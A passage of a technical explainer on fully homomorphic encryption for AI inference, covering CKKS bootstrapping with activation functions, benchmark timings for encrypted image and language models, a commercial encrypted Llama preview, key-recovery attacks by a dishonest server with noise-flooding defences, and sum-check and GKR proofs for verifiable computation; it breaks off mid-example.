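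To apply ReLU during bootstrapping, the server has to change the order of the steps. In the order described above, the slots hold coefficients during the sine step, and applying ReLU to them would be useless because each coefficient is a mixture of all the network's values. The server instead moves the slots to the coefficients, raises the modulus, moves the coefficients to the slots, and then applies the repeating function. Just before this last step, each slot holds one of the network's values plus a multiple of q₀. Ordinary bootstrapping now often uses this order too, partly because the first transform then runs on a small modulus.

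For small integers, the server can apply a lookup table much as TFHE does. It evaluates e^(2πit/q₀) instead of the sine, which removes multiples of q₀ because each one is a full turn around the circle. If the messages are 0 to 3, the slots then hold 1, i, −1 or −i, and a polynomial of degree 3 maps these four points to the four table entries. Its coefficients can be chosen so that a small error in the input barely changes the output, which reduces the noise as TFHE's table does. For a table with p entries, the polynomial has degree p − 1, but the server needs only about √(2p) ciphertext multiplications to evaluate it.

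Agulló-Domingo and colleagues ran this on the same RTX 4090. Bootstrapping 32,768 six-bit numbers at once took 31.4 milliseconds, about twice as long as TFHE-rs needed for one. Bootstrapping a ciphertext with 64 numbers took 9.49 milliseconds, less than TFHE-rs takes for one number. Per number, the larger batch is about 16,000 times faster than TFHE-rs, but that overstates the advantage because one TFHE bootstrap doesn't keep a graphics card busy. The CKKS version processes 78 times as many bits per second as a TFHE implementation that fills the card with 16,384 one-bit bootstraps at a time. The ciphertexts in these tests come out with no levels left, so a server would need larger and slower parameters to compute a matrix product next.

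The first test of lookup tables in a CKKS network gave mixed results. In *From LUT to Layer*, Saldanha, Horn and colleagues classified handwritten digits with a two-layer network on a laptop processor, and compared tables with ordinary bootstrapping followed by a polynomial. With 100 hidden neurons and ReLU, an image took 99 seconds with the table and 351 without it. But bootstrapping with the table took 48 seconds, while ordinary bootstrapping and the polynomial together took 25. Nearly all the savings came from the first matrix product, which took 48 seconds instead of 301. Saldanha and colleagues attribute this to the product running at level 28 instead of 32, but that difference seems too small to explain a sixfold gap.

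Rounding the inputs to small integers can also reduce accuracy. On 50 test images, the ReLU network with 30 hidden neurons classified 78% correctly with tables and 96% with polynomials. With the sign function and 100 neurons, accuracy was 86% with tables and 58% with polynomials, which approximate the sign function poorly. Each image counts for 2 percentage points, so only large gaps are meaningful.

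### ReLU and convolution inside the bootstrap

Real numbers don't need a table. Yang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *RBOOT*, build ReLU from the sine and arcsine that the bootstrap may contain anyway. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, they need a repeating version of x and one of |x|. With x measured in units of q₀, the formula is

ReLU(x) = arcsin(sin 2πx)/4π + arcsin(−cos 4πx)/8π + 1/16.

Suppose the message is 0.1 and the unknown multiple is 1, so x = 1.1. The first term gives 0.05 and the other two together give 0.05, for a total of 0.1. If the message is −0.1, then x = 0.9, the first term gives −0.05, and the other two still give 0.05, so the total is 0. The cosine takes little extra computation, because applying the doubling formula once more to the sine gives −cos 4πx and uses only one more level.

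The arcsine is the most demanding part to compute. It becomes infinitely steep at −1 and 1, and at −1 it produces the corner of ReLU. A degree-127 polynomial keeps the ReLU error below about 2^(−14), except within about 0.001 of zero, where the error can reach 2^(−9.6). At this precision, ReLU adds eight levels to the bootstrap instead of 14.

Yang and colleagues compared this with FHE-MP-CNN, an open-source implementation that bootstraps first and then applies the polynomial ReLU. Both ran on one thread of a 2.5 GHz Xeon processor:

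| CIFAR-10 network | FHE-MP-CNN | *RBOOT* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-20 | 2,482 s | 917 s |
| ResNet-56 | 7,469 s | 2,664 s |
| Peak memory | 288 GB | 52.6 GB |

Some of the gain is indirect, because needing fewer levels leaves room for a larger key-switching factor P, which makes the evaluation keys smaller and key switching faster. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that faster systems than their baseline exist. The compiler by Ebel and colleagues, which uses ordinary bootstrapping, took 618 seconds for ResNet-20, though on different hardware. The two approaches improve different parts of the computation, so a system could use both.

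The encrypted network made the same predictions as the baseline on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images. On unencrypted data, the least precise version, which approximated arcsine with a degree-15 polynomial and had an error of about 2^(−9), lowered ResNet-20's accuracy from 92.60% to 92.59%. Lee and colleagues' ResNet-20 reached only about 20% accuracy with a smaller error of 2^(−10), so the two tests probably scaled their inputs differently.

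The message must also stay below a quarter of q₀. At x = 0.3, the formula gives 0.2 instead of 0.3, because the repeating function starts to decrease past 0.25. A message slightly out of range doesn't become astronomically large, as it would with an ordinary polynomial, because the arcsine's input always lies between −1 and 1.

The bootstrap can also include a convolution. Moving slots to coefficients and applying a convolution both multiply by a known matrix, so the server can combine the two in advance and apply them together. *BootNet* (Yang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this and adds the ReLU from *RBOOT*, so each layer of an image network takes a single combined bootstrap. ResNets complicate this because they add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, and *BootNet* schedules the bootstraps so that these shortcuts need half as many. On several ResNets for ImageNet, it was 67%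 to 73% faster than *Orion* and needed 76% to 90% less storage, with the same accuracy as the unencrypted networks. A smaller version runs at N = 32,768 and needs a further 30% to 55% less storage at about the same speed, but its security is slightly lower, at just over 120 bits.

For transformers, *Bootstrapping is All You Need* (Xiao, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) likewise merges the matrix products with known weights into the slots-to-coefficients step. This reduced the running time to 349.5 seconds, from 662.3 for the best earlier system. The client and server also exchange 16.1 megabytes instead of 48.3, since a network that needs fewer levels can use smaller ciphertexts. Transformers are more sensitive than image networks to errors in their activations, so Xiao and colleagues fit a sum of sines and cosines to each activation function to minimize the largest error.

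Higher precision requires larger parameters. On a workstation graphics card, Agulló-Domingo and colleagues refreshed 16,384 real numbers and applied GELU to them in 5.55 milliseconds. Refreshing alone took 4.82 milliseconds. But the results were accurate to only 7.4 bits, an error of about 0.006, and had one level left. Their most precise setting reaches 28.5 bits and leaves 23 levels, but it needs a ring of degree 131,072, four times the degree used in the first test.

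## Speed, accuracy and cost of encrypted inference

One bootstrap takes a few milliseconds on a graphics processor, but a large network needs hundreds or more, plus the matrix products between them. Running times for whole networks almost always come from the people who built the system, on hardware they chose, so small differences between systems mean little.

### Image classifiers

The 2016 digit classifier with squared activations took about 250 seconds per run on a single PC. Each run could process up to 4,096 images, or about 59,000 an hour, but a run with only one image took just as long.

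ResNet-20 was much harder because of its 19 ReLU layers. Li and colleagues list the times other teams reported for one CIFAR-10 image under CKKS. An early implementation took half an hour, a version that packed the convolutions better took 368 seconds, and one that needs fewer rotation keys took about five minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory on a laptop. *DuetFHE* has since processed a pair of images in 660 milliseconds. Li and colleagues' own system takes 16.9 seconds and sends 10.5 megabytes, but the client computes the early layers.

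### Transformers

Transformers are usually tested on BERT-base with a 128-token text. THOR took 602 seconds on one A100 graphics processor. Lim and colleagues compare it with two later CKKS systems. Powerformer replaces some of the network's functions with ones that need less computation, retrains the network, and takes 344 seconds. Tricycle, which Lim developed, keeps the original functions and takes 100.55 seconds. Lim and colleagues report that the polynomial approximations in such systems reduce accuracy very little.

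Language models that write text are even harder to run, because the server has to run the network again for every new token. Ordinary software caches the matrices K and V from earlier tokens, so it computes only one new row of each per token. Under encryption, both the cache and the token the server has just chosen are encrypted, so the server must turn that token into a vector without knowing which one it is. For the prompt, the client does this step. Earlier in 2026, Lim and colleagues still called a single system with all these parts an open problem.

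Most work on larger models therefore measures one pass over a prompt. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* presents Themis, which processes 128 tokens with Llama 3 8B in 366.4 seconds on one H100 graphics processor and uses 58.9 gibibytes of its memory. THOR's method took 1,651.9 seconds on the same machine. This comparison is fairer than most because the hardware was the same, although the Themis team ran the competing method itself.

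Cerium, an earlier system, runs the same task on eight H100s in 295 seconds, a little faster than Themis but with about six times as much processor time. *TurboFHE* (2026) automatically plans how to divide the work. With Cerium's Llama implementation, it gets a speedup of 5.56 to 6.34 from eight graphics processors and is up to 1.24 times faster than Cerium.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, make much longer prompts practical by encrypting only the end of the prompt. A hospital could send long general instructions unencrypted, followed by the patient's record in encrypted form. The server processes the public part as usual and gets an unencrypted cache. When it then processes the encrypted tokens, most of the attention work multiplies a ciphertext by known numbers instead of by another ciphertext. Park and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B on 4,096 tokens,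 with only the last 128 encrypted. On eight RTX 4090s, the prompt took 85 seconds and each output token took 33 seconds.

Large models also produce a few internal values that are far bigger than the rest, which forces the designer to use wide intervals and high-degree polynomials. Park and colleagues reduce these outliers without retraining. They put some extra tokens in front of the prompt, and they rotate the network's vectors in space so that one large entry is spread over many. A rotation can turn (10, 0, 0, 0) into (5, 5, 5, 5), for example, which has the same length but half the maximum. (This kind of rotation has nothing to do with rotating the slots of a ciphertext.)

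### Bel-0

On 30 November 2026 Belfort, a company that grew out of a Leuven cryptography group, released Bel-0 as a public research preview. It runs Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with its original weights. In *Bel-0 Runs an AI Chatbot on Data It Never Decrypts*, Faisal (2026) reports that Bel-0 uses CKKS at a stated 128-bit security level. All 32 layers and the choice of the next token run under encryption, so the client doesn't have to decrypt anything until the answer arrives.

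The speed figures come from Belfort itself. Its chief executive, De Poorter (2026), writes in *Bel-0 never sees your prompt. It still knows the answer* that Bel-0 runs on eight Nvidia B200 graphics processors, starts answering within five seconds and then generates about two tokens per second. The company's limitations page gives a more exact rate of 1.7 tokens per second, at which a 100-token answer takes about a minute. Prompts can have at most 128 tokens, and prompt and answer together at most 513, so the longest answer to a full prompt has 385 tokens and takes nearly four minutes.

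| System | Network | Prompt | Hardware | Time to process the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Themis | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366 s |
| Cerium | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 8 H100 | 295 s |
| Cerium | Llama 3 8B | 128 tokens | 8 B200 | 134 s |
| Park and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 4,096 tokens, 128 encrypted | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s |
| Bel-0 | Llama 3.1 8B | up to 128 tokens | 8 B200 | under 5 s |

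The announcement says Bel-0 is more than 20 times faster than the best academic prototypes, but doesn't name them. This is consistent with the table, where Cerium takes about 27 times as long on the same hardware. The announcement doesn't compare Bel-0's accuracy with that of the unencrypted model. Bel-0 uses the original weights, so it loses no accuracy to retraining, but the polynomials and noise could still cause errors.

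Belfort recommends Bel-0 for jobs that can run overnight, such as classifying documents or summarising records. Each conversation is one prompt and one answer, because remembering earlier exchanges would need a longer context. A request with a 100-token answer adds only about 1.4 megabytes of network traffic, including about 0.5 megabytes for the encrypted prompt.

The cost is another matter. The preview serves one user at a time, so eight B200s produce 1.7 tokens per second between them. If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, that is about 190 tokens per dollar. Belfort estimates that several users sharing one B200 could get 2,800, and plans to offer this in 2027. For the unencrypted model, sdan, in *99.5k tps on a B200*, reports 99,500 tokens per second on a single B200, which at the same rent is about 90 million tokens per dollar, or 32,000 times Belfort's estimate. (The 99,500 is probably a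 total over many simultaneous requests, so it bears on the cost and not on how fast one user gets an answer.)

The preview doesn't protect anyone's data. De Poorter writes that "only the user holds the key to read the answer", and Belfort makes the same claim on its demo page. But all users of the preview share one secret key, which a program generates from a starting number called the seed. The same seed always produces the same key, and Belfort has published the seed in the appendix to its white paper. Anyone who obtains a ciphertext from the preview can therefore decrypt it, and Belfort receives all of them.

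Belfort discloses this on its limitations page. Both the announcement and the demo page warn against using real sensitive data, although the demo page also invites visitors to "try a sensitive question", with suggestions that include lab results and family history. The sentence about the key is true of the design, and testers have already run Bel-0 with their own keys, but it isn't true of the publicly available service.

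Belfort says it uses one shared key for convenience. Every secret key needs its own set of evaluation keys, which takes up about 45 gigabytes. A hospital with a connection of 100 megabits per second would need an hour to upload a set, though only once. A server with a thousand clients, each with its own secret key, would have to store 45 terabytes of evaluation keys and load the right set before each job, whereas Belfort stores only one set.

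Separate keys would restore confidentiality but not integrity, since Bel-0, as Belfort acknowledges, gives no proof that the server ran the right model.

### Small models compiled with HEIR

Plenty of useful networks are much smaller than Llama. Kun, who works on Google's compiler HEIR, timed four of them on encrypted inputs, using a single processor thread:

| Model | Time per prediction |
| --- | --- |
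| Credit card fraud detector | 2 s |
| Network anomaly detector, a group of autoencoders | 30 s |
| Recommender model, adapted for encryption | 5 min |
| Hotword detector, a 10-layer convolutional network | 20 min |

(An autoencoder learns to reproduce normal data, so a bad reproduction is a sign that something is unusual.)

The last three need between 60 and 90 gibibytes of memory. The fraud detector needs so much less computation partly because it never bootstraps. The first matrix product takes about 1.2 of its two seconds. That time excludes the network, the one-off work of creating and uploading the keys, and about half a second of server preparation that depends only on the model.

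The encrypted fraud detector's output is about 2 bits less precise than the ordinary model's. In Kun's example, the detector scores the payment 16.5 for legitimate and −16.8 for fraud, so a small error can't change the verdict. It could matter for a payment where the two scores are close. The developer can increase precision by using slower settings, but Kun says that choosing them still takes expertise in homomorphic encryption.

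Kun's colleagues have run the encrypted recommender model in about 500 milliseconds on one graphics processor similar to an H100. The unencrypted model takes 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, so the encrypted one is about 50 times slower. This ratio somewhat understates the slowdown from encryption, because only the encrypted model ran on a graphics processor. Half a second is short enough for many services, but nothing in Bel-0's class comes close to that speed.

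### Where the time goes

Li and colleagues quote two ResNet-20 implementations in which bootstrapping took 72.6% and 82.3% of the running time. Its share was about 80% in the encrypted BERT of *MOAI*. Most of the work in a bootstrap is key switching, which relies heavily on number-theoretic transforms.

Daksha, Guzelhan and colleagues (2026), in *FHECore*, timed the operations in four CKKS programs on an A100: a bootstrap, the training of a simple statistical model, ResNet-20 and a very small BERT. Transforms took 66% of the time, simple arithmetic on individual numbers 16.4% and base conversion 12.6%.

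Key switching requires the remainders of each coefficient modulo some new primes, and base conversion computes them from the remainders the server already has. With the primes 13 and 17, the number 180 is stored as (11, 10). To find its remainder modulo 19, the server proceeds as follows:

1. Multiply 11 by 10 modulo 13, which gives 6, and multiply 10 by 4 modulo 17, which also gives 6. (The factors 10 and 4 depend only on the primes, so the server computes them once.)
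2. Add 6 × 17 and 6 × 13 to get 180.
3. Reduce modulo 19 to get 9.

The server can do the additions modulo 19 from the start, so it never has to write out the full number. For some numbers the sum is too large by a multiple of 13 × 17, but key switching is designed to tolerate this error.

Daksha and colleagues took these measurements after applying known methods to reduce memory traffic, which Garimella and colleagues had found to be the main limit. The A100 has 40 megabytes of shared fast memory on the chip, but a single evaluation key of the size estimated earlier takes up 140 megabytes, so the processor has to fetch the key from slower memory in pieces every time it switches keys.

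### Graphics processors and special chips

Graphics processors suit FHE because it applies the same operation to thousands of coefficients at once. *EncryptedLLM* reports that an encrypted pass through GPT-2 ran more than 200 times faster on a graphics processor than on a CPU. For TFHE's table lookups, *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference* reports a speedup of up to 15.54 times on one GPT-2 layer.

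But manufacturers now design these chips for ordinary neural networks, whose numbers often have 8 bits or fewer. The fastest units on the chip multiply matrices of such short numbers, whereas FHE needs 32- or 64-bit whole numbers and a remainder after each multiplication. Programmers can cut the long numbers into 8-bit pieces, but reassembling them takes nearly 40% of a transform's time. Daksha and colleagues expect the mismatch to grow, since Nvidia reduced support for 32-bit whole numbers in its recent Blackwell generation. The mismatch hasn't stopped progress so far. Cerium ran more than twice as fast on the B200, a Blackwell chip, as on the older H100.

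One proposal is to add a small unit to the graphics processor that multiplies matrices modulo a prime. The same unit can handle both of the main tasks, transforms and base conversions, because both are matrix products of this kind. In simulations it made whole programs 2.12 times faster and halved the time for a bootstrap, while enlarging the chip by 2.4%. Nobody has built it, and a manufacturer would have to decide that FHE is worth the space. Transforms and base conversions take 78.6% of the time, so even if they took none at all, the programs would run at most 4.7 times faster.

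A chip built only for FHE can avoid more of the waste. Daksha and colleagues acknowledge that such chips use less power and space than graphics processors for the same work. But designing one takes years and millions of dollars, and FHE algorithms may have changed by the time it is ready. Reprogrammable chips (FPGAs) avoid that risk, but they have small on-chip memories and low clock speeds.

Belfort is still developing a specialized chip. CORDIS's *Enabling cost, energy and time efficient fully homomorphic encryption* describes BELFORT ASIC, a project to develop hardware for FHE with funding from the European Innovation Council. De Poorter says that Bel-1, a model designed for encryption from the start, will come out in 2027, and that dedicated hardware will follow. The company aims for encrypted AI to cost less than running a model in-house by 2029.

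## What a dishonest server can do, and what a proof must show

Take the 70-year-old patient with 2 earlier stays again. The agreed network gives −0.1 before the sigmoid, and a risk of 47.5%. A dishonest server has several ways to return something else:

- It can make up an answer, such as an encryption of "2% risk" for every patient.
- It can run a cheaper network. If it ignores the earlier stays, it computes 0.03 × 70 − 3 = −0.9, a risk of 28.9%, and saves a rotation.
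- It can skip layers. Each layer of a transformer adds a correction to the numbers it receives, so the numbers have the same format after 24 layers as after 32. Stopping at 24 saves about a quarter of the work.
- It can reuse an old result. The ciphertext it returned for another patient last week still decrypts, because the hospital still has the same key.
- It can add an offset. Adding 0.2 to the encrypted result turns 47.5% into 67.5%, and the server doesn't need to know either number.

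FHE can't prevent any of this, because an honest server uses the same operations. In the toy ciphertext, adding 100 to b changes the decrypted polynomial from 301 + 199X to 401 + 199X. An honest server subtracts the 3 in the readmission formula the same way.

A ciphertext also contains no record of the computation that produced it. The size of its noise depends slightly on that computation, but a company that wants to hide its network from clients may remove even this trace with bootstrapping or extra noise, as Viand and colleagues describe.

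### Learning from the client's reaction

The server never sees the decrypted result, but it may see what the client does next. The client might ask for the job again, complain, or stop sending work.

Suppose one of the encrypted inputs is a flag d, which is 1 if the patient has diabetes and 0 otherwise. The server multiplies its prediction by 1 − d, so the hospital gets the usual 47.5% for a patient without diabetes but 0% for a patient with it. The hospital finds the 0% implausible and asks for a new run. From that one request, the server learns that the patient has diabetes, without breaking the encryption.

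With more reactions, the server can get the key. In the exact BFV version of the toy example, the client computes 300,001 + 199,999X and rounds to multiples of 100,000 to get 3 + 2X. Suppose the 3 is a ward number, and the hospital asks for a new run if it comes back wrong. The server adds offsets to the first coefficient:

1. With an offset of 49,998, the client gets 349,999, which still rounds to 3, and accepts.
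2. With 49,999, it gets 350,000, which rounds to 4, and complains.
3. The coefficient must therefore have been 300,001, so its noise is 1.

If the noise lies between −100 and 100, the server finds it in eight tries by halving the range each time. The server may not know that the ward number is 3, but there are only ten possibilities. If the hospital checks the second number too, the server can find its noise in the same way. It then knows b + a·s exactly, and it already has a and b, so it can solve for s. A real TFHE key has several hundred unknown bits, and the server needs about one equation for each, so it has to observe thousands of reactions.

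A client that hands over whole decrypted results reveals its key much faster. The server already holds an encryption of s² among the evaluation keys and can return it as the result. In the toy ring, s² is −2X, and only 1 − X and −1 + X have that square. Viand and colleagues point out that such a ciphertext looks like any other, so the client can't filter it out. They cite practical key-recovery attacks on all the major FHE schemes.

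### Publishing a CKKS result

A server that computes everything correctly can still recover a CKKS client's key if it sees the decrypted result. *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (Li and Micciancio, 2021) points out that this result still contains the encryption noise. Anyone who has both the ciphertext and the decrypted result can therefore cancel the noise and recover the key.

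In the toy example, the ciphertext is b = −58 + 474X and a = 317 + 42X. The client decrypts it to 3.01 + 1.99X and publishes that. The attacker then does the following:

1. Multiply by 100 to get 301 + 199X, which is b + a·s.
2. Subtract b, which leaves a·s = 359 − 275X.
3. Multiply both sides by 317 − 42X. The left side becomes (317² + 42²)·s = 102,253·s, and the right side becomes 102,253 − 102,253X.
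4. Divide by 102,253 to get s = 1 − X.

If the client had published 3 + 2X, the attacker would have got 358 − 274X in step 2, which is a·s − e, so the noise would still protect the key.

Li and Micciancio tested the attack on four libraries, HEAAN, SEAL, HElib and PALISADE, with N = 65,536. They computed variances, exponentials and logistic functions under encryption, and in most settings they recovered the key in all 100 runs. A run took at most about a minute, mostly spent making keys and computing on ciphertexts. More accurate libraries were easier to attack. The attack failed only when the scaled numbers were so large that the client's floating-point rounding disturbed them, and this protection is accidental.

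This attack threatens a hospital only if it shares its predictions. In Li and Micciancio's example, several hospitals upload records encrypted under one public key, and an investigator receives a statistic computed from all the records. Someone with that statistic and its ciphertext could recover the secret key and read every hospital's records.

CKKS meets the usual definition of secrecy, in which an attacker tries to guess which of two messages was encrypted and never sees any decrypted results. For an exact scheme, the definition doesn't need to include those results, because an attacker who knows the inputs can work them out. Li and Micciancio proposed a stricter definition, IND-CPA-D, which CKKS fails. In it, the attacker also chooses computations and sees their decrypted results, but only those that should be the same for both candidate messages, since otherwise guessing would be trivial.

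### Hiding the noise under more noise

The client can protect itself by adding fresh random noise to a result before sharing it, a defense called noise flooding. If it adds 40 − 70X to 301 + 199X, it publishes 3.41 + 1.29X, and the attacker's equation is off by 40 − 70X. But the published numbers are wrong in the first decimal place. The added noise has to be far larger than the original noise, or the attacker can still detect the original noise statistically.

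Li, Micciancio and colleagues, in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption using Differential Privacy*, proved that Gaussian noise is enough and calculated how much the client needs. The amount is about 75 bits at the usual security level, or about 45 if the client accepts that an attacker with unlimited computing power might have an advantage of up to 2^(−64). They also proved that much less noise would be insecure. To keep 20 correct bits under 45 bits of flooding, the scaled result must be about 65 bits larger than the original noise. That is more than one 40- to 60-bit prime can hold, so the client has to reserve extra modulus for the last step.

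OpenFHE, a widely used encryption library, adds only a little noise by default, as a safeguard against accidental sharing. According to an answer on its forum, *In CKKS, does OpenFHE always add the noise before decoding?*, this is comparable to the noise already present, while the library's flooding mode adds about 30 bits more. If the client decrypts the same ciphertext repeatedly, the attacker can soon average out the small default noise.

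The amount of noise also depends on how many results the client shares. Under a simple analysis, the width of the noise grows in proportion to that number. *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that growth with the square root of the number is enough. For a million shared results, the noise then needs 10 extra bits instead of 20.

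The client must also know how large the original noise can be. Many libraries estimate this for the average case, assuming that the errors of different ciphertexts partly cancel. Adding 10,000 independent ciphertexts makes the noise about 100 times larger, but adding 10,000 copies of the same ciphertext makes it 10,000 times larger. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues recovered keys from CKKS despite noise flooding, because the client had used average-case estimates to decide how much noise to add. They concluded that the client must use the worst case. Li, Micciancio and colleagues showed that measuring the noise in each result with the secret key doesn't work either, because the amount of added noise then gives information away.

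Li and Micciancio had also claimed that exact schemes are immune. Cheon, Choe and colleagues, in *Attacks Against the IND-CPAD Security of Exact FHE Schemes*, showed that this holds only if decryption practically never fails. They attacked OpenFHE's version of BFV by adding an encryption of zero to itself until the noise corrupted the message. The decrypted result should have been zero, so whatever came out was noise, and they used it to recover the key. For the TFHE-rs library, 256 failed bootstraps were enough to recover the key in a simulation. With the default settings they studied, though, one processor thread would need about 300 years to produce a single failed bootstrap.

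Applications don't always use these defences. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) runs OpenFHE's default mode, assumes an honest-but-curious server and does not claim IND-CPA-D security.

### What a verifiable scheme has to guarantee

Viand and colleagues defined verifiable FHE with these attacks in mind. The server returns its result with a tag, such as a proof, which the client uses to decide whether to accept the result. As in any FHE scheme, an honest result must decrypt to f(x). As in ordinary proofs, completeness means that the client accepts every honest result, and soundness means that the client has only a negligible probability of accepting a ciphertext that decrypts to anything other than f(x). Privacy means that the input stays secret even if the server can submit ciphertexts of its choice, learn which ones the client accepts, and see the accepted ones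 decrypted.

In the privacy test, the attacker must stop submitting ciphertexts before it receives the one whose content it has to guess. Otherwise it could honestly run the network on that ciphertext and ask for the result.

Earlier definitions were weaker, and many let the server learn only whether the client had accepted its proof, not what happened after decryption. Viand and colleagues call this inconsistent, because it assumes a server that cheats on the computation but ignores the client's reactions. The survey *Verifiable Privacy-Preserving Computing* (2023) similarly criticises definitions that cover only the authentication tag rather than the whole system.

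Checking the proof before decrypting protects privacy, because a forged ciphertext is then never decrypted with the secret key. If the check uses only public information, the server learns nothing from the verdict, since it could run the check itself. Some schemes that require less computation need secret test values for the check, and the verdict can then reveal those values. Chatel, Knabenhans and colleagues (2022) say in *Verifiable Encodings for Secure Homomorphic Analytics* that their scheme would be vulnerable if the server learned the outcome, so they assume that the client sends a fixed number of requests at regular intervals, with dummy requests where necessary. Chaturvedi et al. propose running both the check and the decryption inside a garbled circuit, a technique for computing on hidden values, so that the server can't observe either.

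Soundness guarantees less when the client doesn't know the weights, because an ordinary proof then shows only that some weights give this result. The company could set both weights in the readmission formula to zero, choose any constant, and truthfully prove that it followed the formula. It could also choose weights so large that the result overflows, then watch how the hospital reacts. The proof therefore has to show that the weights are within a safe range and are the ones the company agreed to use.

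Checking a proof must also take less time than doing the computation, and the fair comparison is often with running the network on unencrypted data. Kun's fraud detector takes half a millisecond on such data, so a proof that takes 10 milliseconds to check would be useless to a client that had the weights. The proof is useful if the weights are secret or the network is too large for the client to run.

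### What "correct" means for approximate results

An honest CKKS server might return −0.1003 instead of −0.1, so a client that accepted only f(x) exactly would reject honest results. The client can instead accept any result within a tolerance, such as an error bound it calculates from the computation. But a dishonest server can then move the result anywhere within the tolerance. If the tolerance is one percentage point, the server can turn 47.5% into 48.4%, which would trigger an intervention if the hospital intervenes above 48%.

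A proof about the ciphertexts leaves no such room, because the statement to prove is exact even though the message is approximate. The server's operations on CKKS ciphertexts are whole-number arithmetic with fixed rounding rules, so a given input, set of evaluation keys and sequence of operations produces exactly one output ciphertext.

The server then has to follow the agreed sequence of operations exactly. Multiplying eight ciphertexts in pairs gives the same product as multiplying them one after another, but different noise. *Teaching an Old Dog New Tricks* (2024) therefore uses a stricter definition of soundness than the usual one, which lets the server run a different circuit for the same function.

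Even a perfect proof of this kind covers only the polynomial version of the network. If a record pushes a value outside the range where an activation polynomial is accurate, the output is nonsense but the proof is still valid.

### Does Bel-0 need a proof?

Belfort says that Bel-0's server could run a different model and return the result as a valid encryption. It says this "is not a weakness of encrypted computing", because conventional cloud AI services don't prove to clients which model they ran either. Researchers on verifiable FHE are less willing to trust the server. In slides for a 2026 talk on *Batch, Pack, and Prove*, Cascudo, Costache and colleagues mock the standard solution, "Assume a semi-honest adversary!", because it does nothing to stop malicious ones.

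Belfort is right about ordinary services, though some offer weaker evidence. Cohere's *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* describes a beta service with attestation, in which the hardware reports which software it is running. Users still have to trust the chip's maker, and attestation doesn't prove that the answer is correct.

But the comparison works only for correctness. An ordinary provider can already read the prompt, so it gains no access to the data by tampering with the answer. Bel-0's users encrypt because they don't want to trust the provider, and a tampered answer can help the provider learn what they encrypted. In Belfort's announcement, De Poorter argues that a provider's promise can't prevent "an acquisition, a change in terms or a breach". An intruder who takes over the server has no reason to follow the protocol, so the honest-but-curious assumption may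 fail after a breach.

The researchers' objection is therefore sound, but how much it matters depends on what the server can observe. An intruder who only copies ciphertexts learns nothing from them. An active intruder needs to see how users react, and a chat service reveals some of their reactions. A user who gets gibberish may send the prompt again within seconds, or stop an answer halfway, which the server could notice because Bel-0 streams its answers token by token. People also do both for other reasons, so the signal is unreliable, and recovering a key this way would take a great many requests. The trick with the diabetes flag needs far fewer. Li and Micciancio's attack matters less here, since an answer in words doesn't normally show the noise in the numbers behind it.

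(None of this matters for the public preview, whose secret key anyone can already compute.)

A future client with its own key could also protect its privacy by hiding its reactions. A hospital that runs its jobs overnight could send the same number of records every night, whatever came back the night before, so the server would have almost nothing to observe. But the hospital could still receive wrong summaries, and it couldn't ask for a new run when it noticed one.

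## Short proofs of long computations, and why ring arithmetic fits them badly

A proof about the ciphertexts has to reveal a single wrong step among billions, which a random sample of steps would probably miss. Proof systems therefore turn the whole computation into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, just as two different straight lines cross at most once. A false polynomial differs from the true one almost everywhere, so the client can almost certainly detect it by checking one random point.

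The arithmetic is modulo a prime, so every number except 0 has a multiplicative inverse, which makes the number system a field. Real systems draw their random points from at least 2^128 possibilities, but the examples here mostly use the prime 101.

### Checking a sum

The sum-check protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets a client check a huge sum with very little work. Suppose the server claims that

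g(x, y) = x + 2xy + 3y

adds up to 10 over the four inputs in which x and y are 0 or 1.

1. The server adds up over y and leaves x open. It sends g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = 4X + 3.
2. The client checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to 10, which they do, since 3 + 7 = 10. It then picks a random challenge, say 5, and computes 4 × 5 + 3 = 23.
3. The server now has to show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 23. It sends g(5, Y) = 5 + 13Y.
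4. The client checks that 5 + 18 = 23, picks another challenge, say 7, and computes 5 + 13 × 7 = 96.
5. The client evaluates g itself at that one point. Since g(5, 7) = 5 + 70 + 21 = 96, it accepts.

The client evaluated g once instead of four times. With 30 variables the sum would have over a billion terms, and the client would still need only 30 rounds and one evaluation.

Suppose the server claims 11 instead. The honest message 4X + 3 would fail the first check, so the server has to send another line whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 11, such as 5X + 3. At the challenge 5 this gives 28 instead of the true value, 23, so the server has a new false claim to defend. It can send 5 + 18Y, which passes the next check. But at the challenge 7 this gives 131, or 30 modulo 101, which doesn't match the client's own evaluation, 96.

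The server succeeds only if a challenge lands on the one point where the false line meets the true one. This happens with probability at most 1/101 in each round, so at most 2/101 in total. *A divide-and-conquer sumcheck protocol* (2025) gives the general bound as μd/|F| for μ variables, degree d in each variable and |F| possible challenges. With 30 variables, degree 3 and 2^128 challenges, this is less than 2^(−121). The client must also reject polynomials whose degree is too high, since these could meet the true polynomial at more points. Sum-check's soundness also has a computer-checked proof, which *Soundness of the GKR Protocol for Sparse-Merkle Updates, with a Machine-Checked Core* (2026) builds on.

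### From a sum to a whole circuit

The GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, uses sum-check to verify a circuit one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. A circuit for a weighted sum with weights 3 and 5 and inputs 2 and 4 first computes the products 6 and 20, then adds them to get 26.

1. The server writes the two products as a line that takes the values 6 at 0 and 20 at 1, W(X) = 6 + 14X. The client checks that W(0) + W(1) = 26, picks the challenge 9, and gets W(9) = 132, or 31 modulo 101.
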